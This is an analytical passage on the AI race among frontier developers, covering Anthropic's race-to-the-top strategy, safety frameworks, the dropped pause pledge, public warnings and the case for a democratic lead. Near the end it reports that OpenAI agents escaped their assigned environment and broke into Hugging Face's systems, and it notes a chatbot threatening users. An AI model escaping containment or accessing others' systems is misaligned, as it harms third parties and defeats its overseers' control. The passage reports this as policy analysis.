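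Anthropic recognized the danger in this plan and wrote that it must do all it could to keep safety research from speeding up the release of dangerous technologies. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began to deploy Claude only when the gap between it and public systems had narrowed.

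OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and a race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile, estimated that holding Claude back had probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it wasn't clear-cut. The delay may have kept the race from starting a few months earlier, but it did not persuade anyone else to wait.

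In a note titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it did not discuss the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, all of whom would have strong reasons to speed up. He also asked why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. The essay does suggest that other developers might invest in safety methods that make models more useful, and Amodei's answer to this question goes further.

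### The race to the top

Amodei calls his strategy a race to the top, meaning competition in which one company's safety practices press others to match them. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the aim was to set an example that would let every company behave well, not to make Anthropic the one good company. When Amodei called for more regulation the next summer, the chipmaker Nvidia accused Anthropic of lobbying to capture the regulators at the expense of open-source AI, and told Fortune (2025) that this was "not a 'race to the top'".

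In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) described the strategy as a middle way between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly. Anthropic would show that a careful company could succeed commercially, and so "make safety something on which AI companies compete". A month later he defended the strategy against Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed nine reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied that setting an example is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In 2023 Anthropic had wanted frontier models mainly to study them, but by 2026 Amodei also valued the influence they gave it over its rivals.

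The process starts when one company adopts a practice that others think is too expensive or not worth the trouble, and stays in business. Researchers who care about the practice then prefer to work there, customers start asking other suppliers for it, and legislators have a working example to write into law. Each of these pressures makes going without the practice less attractive, like the penalty in the payoff example, until rivals adopt it too. The first company then loses its advantage and needs a new practice to lead with.

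Competing to raise standards should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that somebody with bargaining power wants, such as publishing a safety test. It should work much less well for slowing down, because few customers will pay a company to release its next model later, and the delay gives its rivals time to get ahead.

### Did the rivals follow?

Amodei's favorite example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He told Fridman that Anthropic had invested in it early, when it had no commercial value, and that some researchers joined for that reason. Other companies then built up their own teams. Anthropic lost a hiring advantage as a result, but Amodei considered the change good for the field.

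The dates are consistent with Amodei's explanation. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers described a way to break down a small model's activity into thousands of features that people could interpret, and in May 2024 they applied it to a version of Claude. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 in June, and Google DeepMind released tools of the same kind for its Gemma models in July. No government had asked for this work. But Anthropic's Chris Olah had studied interpretability at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic existed, and another group of researchers published much the same method a few weeks before Anthropic did. Scientists also copy promising methods without pressure from the job market, so the sequence is weak evidence for his explanation.

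Safety frameworks are a better test because they limit what a company may do. They set out which evaluations and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023.

| Company | Framework | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
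| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |

Amazon and Microsoft also published frameworks in February 2025, and Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft.

Dubach pointed out in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks don't prove that Anthropic caused a race to the top, since pressure from regulators could have produced them all. Such pressure is clearly part of the explanation for the later ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind's framework came out a few days before the Seoul summit. OpenAI's followed Anthropic's by only three months and looks more like imitation, but the British government had asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its own summit in November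 2023. The evaluation group ARC Evals had also been promoting such policies, so OpenAI did not need to get the idea from Anthropic.

It is hard to tell whether companies are responding to pressure from governments or imitating Anthropic, because influencing governments is part of Anthropic's strategy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the companies' frameworks became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. A company that publishes a framework because the law requires it may therefore still be following Anthropic's example indirectly. Even a severe critic, CA23 (2026), granted in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic had probably made some of its competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. How much better is unknown, and a company can publish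 a framework while doing little more than it would have done anyway.

### The cost of another competitor

Critics weigh these gains against the effect of adding another strong competitor. In the 2013 model, even a friendly newcomer of ordinary skill slightly increases the risk of disaster. The model does not include the effect that one team's practices can have on what customers and governments demand of the others, and Anthropic's case depends on that effect outweighing the added risk.

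Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving that summer, wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company had "significantly accelerated the AI race". Zarkesh gave three reasons: Anthropic had advanced the frontier itself, Chinese developers had trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI and Google had felt more pressure to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

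The letter also describes how good intentions can make the problem worse. Employees who believe Anthropic is the most responsible developer have an unselfish reason to compromise on safety when caution would let others pass it. They also have a reason to think badly of their rivals, because the more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing against it. In the terms of the 2013 model, Zarkesh was saying that Anthropic's strategy increases enmity. Zarkesh still gave the company considerable credit for its safety research and the precedents it had set.

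Anthropic's position has changed a lot since it held Claude back. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and employees the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. By the fall of 2026, according to Calvin's list, the company was saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that this remark and two other items on the list could have been handled better.

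Amodei responded to the charge of racing by saying that Anthropic had accepted large commercial costs for safety, which in the past year far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. Mowshowitz summarized the examples, which included supporting a California law on frontier AI when regulation was unpopular, using strict filters to block help with biological weapons, and delaying a powerful model called Mythos. He agreed that the costs were substantial but thought Anthropic had little choice in several cases. Amodei also argued that AI would arrive without Anthropic, perhaps first in authoritarian states.

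These replies show that Anthropic is more careful than a company interested only in profit would be. They don't show that its rivals would have moved just as fast without it, which is the point in dispute, and nobody can observe how fast they would have moved. The same competitive pressure that makes rivals feel they must imitate Anthropic on safety also makes them feel they must beat it, which speeds up development.

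### The pledge to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. This was the most demanding practice that Anthropic had offered for others to copy. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a version without that commitment.

Anthropic said that the industry had not agreed about risks as the company had hoped. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Scott Alexander had made almost the same argument against OpenAI in 2015, with a hypothetical "Dr. Amoral" as the developer who sets the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't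 actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). One board member compared the old policy to being tied to a mast, according to Semafor.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises to be more open and to match its rivals' safety efforts. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. It also has separate sections on what the whole industry should do and on commitments that depend on competitors.

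The reasoning is sound but incomplete. In the payoff example, a developer that is careful alone gets −2, and a promise does not improve that payoff. But the same was true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge in the hope that others would come to share its view of the risks. The race to the top had since spread frameworks more successfully than the willingness to pause. Several other developers had published frameworks, but Anthropic evidently did not expect these to make them stop.

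Anthropic denied that it had given in to market pressure and called the change a practical response to new political and competitive conditions. Its explanation still resembles Brandeis's account of the states, which relaxed limits they still believed in. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some asked why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't. This would reverse the race to the top, because Anthropic's example would lower expectations of other companies.

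### The statement of November 2026

By September, Amodei no longer thought that competing on safety was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that capabilities had been advancing very fast since about the summer and that companies had to slow down so work on the risks could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race to the bottom was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the head of the leading company.

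On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

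The signers had little else in common. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they included AI safety researchers, supporters of open-source AI and people who want AI built as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signers by November 24. The number shows how much trust Anthropic had lost, but such a mixed group can't have agreed on what the company should have done instead, since some presumably object to the racing and others to the regulation.

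The statement also says that Anthropic's rivals are racing to build superintelligence. It singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. This argument is more about honesty than comparative danger, so it could be right even if Anthropic were the most careful frontier developer. One signer, Nate Soares, leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026), he said he was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he was confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

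Anthropic had faced a similar charge that fall, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The company replied that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry and that it had always been open about the risks, City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the quality of its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still thought that stopping AI development altogether was "both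 infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

In February, Anthropic had argued that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe. Its November delay was also unilateral, but it was short and Anthropic chose the timing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is limited evidence, but in this case investors did not punish a company for slowing down.

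OpenAI had meanwhile published figures on how well its models predict text, a rough measure of progress that companies usually keep secret. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate and a shared measure could help companies agree on a pace. Askell and colleagues had recommended this sort of openness for building trust. Zarkesh also warned that OpenAI might favor this measure because a limit based on it would suit OpenAI, and that the figures are a poor guide to how much harm a model can do.

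Amodei now wants governments to impose safety standards that Anthropic's example has not brought about. Ortutay reported that he called for mandatory testing by public agencies or organizations licensed by them, and for a law to block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would apply to Anthropic's American rivals whether or not they trusted Anthropic.

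## How the warning came to name companies, 2022–2025

The racers in the 2013 model were unnamed teams, and OpenAI's founders mostly kept their complaints about Google to private emails. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google hurried to build its own chatbot, and in February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added one to its search engine, Bing. "A race starts today," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch.

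Public statements about this race mix three claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI companies are racing, which remarks like Nadella's largely establish. The second is that the race makes them less careful, and showing that requires finding a safeguard that a company gave up because of its rivals. The third is that a company can't stop unless the others do. Only this third claim gives anyone an excuse, so it needs the most scrutiny when the head of a company makes it.

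### Altman's post and the pause letter

Later that February, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which Altman explained how the company meant to proceed. He listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible drawbacks of releasing models, and said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the drawbacks came to outweigh the benefits. He thought developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", and he cited the stop-and-assist clause as one of OpenAI's protections.

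Altman defended frequent releases as a precaution, arguing that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt. But a release also shows competitors what is possible, as ChatGPT had just done. Altman named no rivals and did not claim that they left OpenAI no choice.

A month after Altman's post, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand or reliably control. Altman had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signers quoted this and replied, "We agree. That point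 is now," and they named no developer other than OpenAI.

The letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days before the letter's date, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would then audit. The pause had to be verifiable and include "all key actors", which answers the objection that a careful developer falls behind by stopping alone. If the companies did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (GBH, 2023) reported that some governments were already working on rules for high-risk AI, but a moratorium would have gone much further.

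By May 5 the Future of Life Institute had collected 27,565 signatures, and the total later passed 31,000. No leading developer paused.

Even if everyone had agreed to the threshold, a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI, which was ahead, while its rivals trained models up to that level. The companies might then have come out of the pause in a tighter race than before, and in the public-information case of the 2013 model, a smaller lead means less safety. The plan therefore depended on the safety rules that the companies were supposed to write during the pause.

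In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a very different warning, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). It did not mention companies or competition, so the heads of three leading developers could agree that the technology was dangerous without agreeing that anything was wrong with how they were building it.

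### Critics name Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google that same month. He told the *New York Times* that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft's new version of Bing challenged its search business. The two companies were now in a competition that might be impossible to stop, he said.

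Hinton's account repeats Brandeis's story about New York and New Jersey, this time with a company that held back until a rival led it to stop. Hinton had worked at Google for a decade, so he also had inside knowledge. But on the day of the interview he wrote that Google had acted very responsibly, so he was blaming the competition more than his old employer.

In June, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety devoted a chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* to the "AI race". They quoted Nadella's remark and noted that within weeks Microsoft's chatbot had threatened users. They also quoted an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The email is better evidence than a speech at a product launch because Schillace was not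 addressing the public, but it does not show which things he thought could wait.

Hendrycks and colleagues then gave examples from older industries. Ford was losing sales to imported cars in the 1960s and planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. The car's gas tank was near the rear bumper and could explode in a collision. Boeing rushed out a more fuel-efficient plane to compete with Airbus. It did too little testing and pilot training for a new flight-control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant leaked gas that killed thousands, after the company had cut spending on maintenance and training as profits fell.

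The first two cases fit the argument well. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers face the same pressures that Askell and colleagues credited with keeping drug companies careful. Ford lost in court only after people had died. Bhopal is a weaker example, since a company without competitors might also stop maintaining a plant that was losing money.

In the same chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues also imagined military leaders who believe that automating their weapons carries a 10% chance of human extinction, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Such leaders might accept the risk. A company that loses a race faces nothing comparable, so its leaders would need some other reason to take a risk that large, such as a belief that a rival's victory would be a disaster for everyone.

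In the chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues described OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose good intentions gave way, OpenAI's when it took investors' money and Anthropic's when it became convinced of the "necessity of commercialization". They accepted that many people at both companies cared about safety, but wrote that such values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". They thought that if an existential catastrophe happened, the most likely reason would be that nobody had managed to halt such races, though they gave no probability.

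If the pressure is so strong that anyone in the companies' position would race, naming them identifies who is racing but hardly blames them. But in November 2026, Hendrycks's center accused Anthropic of racing and of weakening its safety pledges, an accusation that makes sense only if the company could have done otherwise.

### The heads of companies describe the pressure

In January 2023, before the race became public, Hassabis told TIME that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things". To speed up its progress, Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April and put him in charge of the combined lab.

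Musk signed the pause letter, but he had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date. When he presented xAI that July, he said that AGI seemed certain to happen, that he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that spectators had little influence over the outcome. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) reports that he also didn't want a "unipolar world where one company dominates in AI" and described xAI as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

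Musk and Altman had made the same argument for founding OpenAI in 2015, when the company to compete with was Google rather than OpenAI. The argument again depends on AGI being impossible to prevent. Musk presented competition as a remedy for monopoly, although the letter he had signed in March described competition as the danger. The two positions are compatible if he wanted everyone to stop and expected nobody to. But anyone with enough money can reason the same way, and each new entrant makes a joint pause harder to arrange.

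Altman spoke more openly about the pressure in interviews than in his post. In March 2023 he told Lex Fridman, "We've got the Moloch problem," using Scott Alexander's name for the trap, but he took comfort from how many people in the field were aware of it. A year later, when Fridman asked about the pros and cons of competing with Google, Meta and xAI, Altman said that competition produced better and cheaper products faster, but that without care it could lead to "an arms race that I'm nervous about" (Fridman, in *Transcript for Sam Altman*). Fridman asked whether he felt the pressure of that race, and he said, "Definitely in some ways, for sure."

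Altman said that OpenAI's staff spent a lot of time talking about the need to prioritize safety, but he did not say what the company had done differently because of the pressure. He assumed that Musk was "not going to race unsafely", since Musk claimed to care a great deal about safety. When Fridman suggested that the companies should collaborate on safety, Altman replied that collaboration was not what Musk was best known for, a sign of high enmity between the two in the terms of the 2013 model.

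Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and then Inflection AI, gave competition less weight. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he argued that powerful technologies are hard to contain because states compete, researchers publish openly, companies want profits and scientists want recognition. If he is right, a pact among the leading companies would remove only some of the pressure to build.

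### Employees on their way out

Jan Leike was the first senior safety researcher to leave OpenAI with a detailed public complaint. He and Ilya Sutskever had led its Superalignment team, which was meant to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Lawfare reported that OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as he and Sutskever had left.

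Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, but he didn't blame a race. His phrase "shiny products" suggests commercial pressure, which may come from rivals or simply from a wish for revenue. Readers who cite his resignation as proof of a race to the bottom are inferring a cause he didn't state.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter about the risks of the technology. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) said that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". It also said that the companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had little obligation to share it, while confidentiality agreements kept employees from speaking. The signers asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns,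 and promise not to retaliate. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and six signed anonymously. Hinton endorsed the letter.

The word "race" does not appear in the letter, and a company with no competitors would also have financial reasons to avoid oversight. But the letter is relevant to the race framing, because the confidentiality agreements silenced employees who had attended the meetings and could often say whether a company gave up a safeguard because of its rivals.

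Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, made the full argument in a January 2025 post, which Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. "An AGI race is a very risky gamble," Adler wrote, adding that no lab knew how to make AI reliably follow human goals and that racing made it less likely that anyone would find out in time. He wrote that the labs seemed "stuck in a really bad equilibrium" in the game-theoretic sense, because even if one wanted to be responsible, others could "cut corners to catch up", which pushed everyone to speed up. He accused the labs collectively and asked them to be candid about what regulation would stop the race.

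On the same day, Altman responded to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had just released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. He called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases in response. This is direct evidence that a rival made OpenAI go faster, though not that OpenAI skipped a test to do so. His response also contrasts with 2023, when he had listed the acceleration of an unsafe race among the reasons for OpenAI to reconsider its releases.

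### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried again on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Signers included Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security advisor. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the total later passed 130,000.

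The pause letter had asked for six months, but the new statement set no time limit, and either of its conditions might never be met. The statement named nobody, but the institute's leaders accused AI companies when they announced it. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that "AI corporations" were "racing toward smarter-than-human AI that is designed to replace people", in a press release reproduced by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

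The institute also published a poll of Americans, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed on the basis of the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that, because people who want more regulation, or have no opinion, may not object to a race. Tegmark also said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence, but another signer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said their demand was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

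The table sets out who said what between 2023 and 2025.

| Speaker | Companies concerned | Are they racing? | Does it harm safety? | Can one stop alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2023 | None named | Perhaps later | It might | Not discussed |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | OpenAI and all other labs | Yes | Yes | Asks all to stop together |
| Hinton, May 2023 | Google and Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Perhaps nobody can stop it |
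| Hendrycks and colleagues, June 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Musk, July 2023 | OpenAI and xAI | Yes | Not discussed | AGI will come anyway |
| Altman, March 2024 | OpenAI and its rivals | In some ways | It might | Not discussed |
| Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | Not discussed | Blames priorities | Not discussed |
| Right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | AI companies | Not discussed | Blames financial incentives | Not discussed |
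| Adler, January 2025 | All labs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aguirre, October 2025 | AI corporations | Yes | Calls the path unsafe | Not discussed |

### Reasons to believe the warnings

The best evidence that company heads mean what they say is that they said similar things in private, long before they had anything to gain from it. Examples include Altman's 2015 emails to Musk and Brockman's 2018 email about the race.

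A company that only wanted to sell software would have been wiser not to issue such warnings, because critics could use them against it. The pause letter used Altman's words against OpenAI, and Russell did much the same in January 2025. He called the race to AGI "a race towards the edge of a cliff" and pointed out that even the chief executives taking part thought the winner might well cause human extinction.

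People with less at stake than a chief executive have also said that a developer can't safely stop alone. Adler said so after he had left OpenAI, and Hendrycks and colleagues had no AI company to defend. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI research if that became necessary.

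After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His post appears in Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

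All this makes it very likely that many of the speakers are sincere about the danger, but it is weaker evidence about why their companies don't slow down. Someone can fear a technology and still want to build it first, for money or glory or out of confidence in their own judgment, and then describe these motives as competitive pressure.

### Reasons for suspicion

A leader who says "we can't stop unless they do" makes the company's conduct somebody else's responsibility. Every competitor can say this about every other without having to prove it. It also lets the speaker look thoughtful while the work continues. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, similarly noticed that the longer departing employees have taken part, the harder it is to distinguish principled dissent from "retrospective absolution".

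The warnings may also help a company get the regulation it wants. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" and then paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. If that is happening here, the companies risk nothing by making public statements, because their lobbyists will defeat any rule that would hurt them. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspected instead that the companies did want rules, in order to shut out competitors. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage. Berkowitz (2026), who reported the challenge in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested a more defensive motive. With elections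 close and Senator Bernie Sanders pressing for a forced pause, putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown "not on its terms".

Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares and had been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei said a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is an honest account of why companies might agree to one, but the leader has a particular reason to want it, because a joint slowdown tends to keep companies in their current positions. Quartz had made a related complaint about an essay Amodei published in January 2026, which warned that AI was giving humanity almost unimaginable power. Quartz said the essay "reads as a positioning statement".

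A warning can be true even if these suspicions about motives are right. Ford's competitors would have gained from a campaign against the Pinto, but its gas tank would have been just as dangerous. The suspicions matter more for choosing a remedy, because a company that exaggerates its helplessness will ask for rules that restrain its rivals as much as itself and will delay the steps it could take alone.

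### What the leaders did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their assigned environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of its frontier model development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no lab had solved the problems of alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet, three days earlier. Curi and colleagues reported that, two days after Pachocki's statement, the company announced that a still stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

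Within nine hours of Amodei's call for a slowdown on September 12, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it. "Dario is right," Musk wrote. Hassabis thought the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Going without the money from a share sale for a time is a real cost, and OpenAI could accept it without waiting for rivals to agree.

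Amodei's plan includes steps a company can take alone and steps that require cooperation. Anthropic immediately promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. To limit how fast they improve their models, companies would have to agree with each other, and they would need government help because competition law makes some such agreements difficult. International limits would come last. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and that it didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

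Admitting evaluators can make a later agreement easier to verify, but it does not slow development. The companies therefore moved first on the measure that least affected their position in the race. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this of developers who sincerely want to slow down but can't do so alone. Developers who wanted credit for restraint without slowing down would do the same. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is better evidence of sincerity, because the company gave up time that a rival could use.

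Amodei has also given a reason for not pausing in 2023 that has nothing to do with rivals. He thinks the models were then too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones, and that studying them for this purpose would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but the signers of the pause letter also wanted time for governments to set up regulators, auditing and liability rules, and none of that work depended on better models.

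*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls the race to the bottom "very real" and concedes that a company at the front "also accelerates the field". Amodei maintains that it is possible to build AI safely and adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". So by his account, Anthropic could stop alone. When leaders say that they can't stop, they usually mean that they would lose their position and that others might continue anyway. That may be a good reason to continue, but it is a judgment about consequences that outsiders are entitled to dispute.

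The judgment depends heavily on who would take the lead instead. Amodei is most concerned about China. He wrote in September that companies in democracies could safely slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese developers allowed.

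## The case that the race must be won

Amodei's condition belongs to an argument that accepts the warning about a race but draws the opposite lesson from it. If rivals will not stop, a careful developer that slows down may only let a less careful one win. The safer course is then for a responsible country or coalition to get far enough ahead that it can afford caution. The argument runs as follows:

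1. More than one country can build superintelligence, and no agreement will reliably stop them from trying.
2. The first to build it may gain decisive power over the rest.
3. An authoritarian government would use that power worse than a democracy would.
4. In a close race nobody has time for safety, but a country with a long lead does.
5. A democracy with a long lead would spend it on safety.

Therefore, democracies should build a long lead and keep it.

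The first three premises make a case for winning that even someone who thought AI perfectly safe could accept. The fourth is the race framing itself. The fifth gets the least defense, although the argument fails as a case for safety without it. Altman's 2015 case for founding OpenAI had much the same form, with Google as the rival instead of China.

### From OpenAI's emails to *Situational Awareness*

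The founders began discussing China in their emails in July 2017, when its government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *OpenAI Email Archives* shows that Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* report on the plan on July 21. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed three stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company that would also make hardware from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)".

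Musk feared that China would take OpenAI's work rather than surpass it. If so, keeping the lead would depend on keeping the work secure. Brockman expected a government to take over the project eventually. The unredacted part of the exchange does not mention safety or any agreement with China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the full argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. For comparison, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. He thought a lead of one to three years on superintelligence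 could be just as decisive, and might even let a country find and destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be fired.

Chinese models were well behind at the time, but Aschenbrenner saw how China could catch up. It could already make chips good enough for AI, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electrical capacity as the United States had in total. It could steal the rest because security at American labs was so poor. He shared Musk's fear and wanted the labs locked down within a year or two.

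He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand the value of being first. Governments would also be too tempted to cheat. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would have gained either country little. But if a few months' lead on superintelligence decides everything, cheating once could be enough to win.

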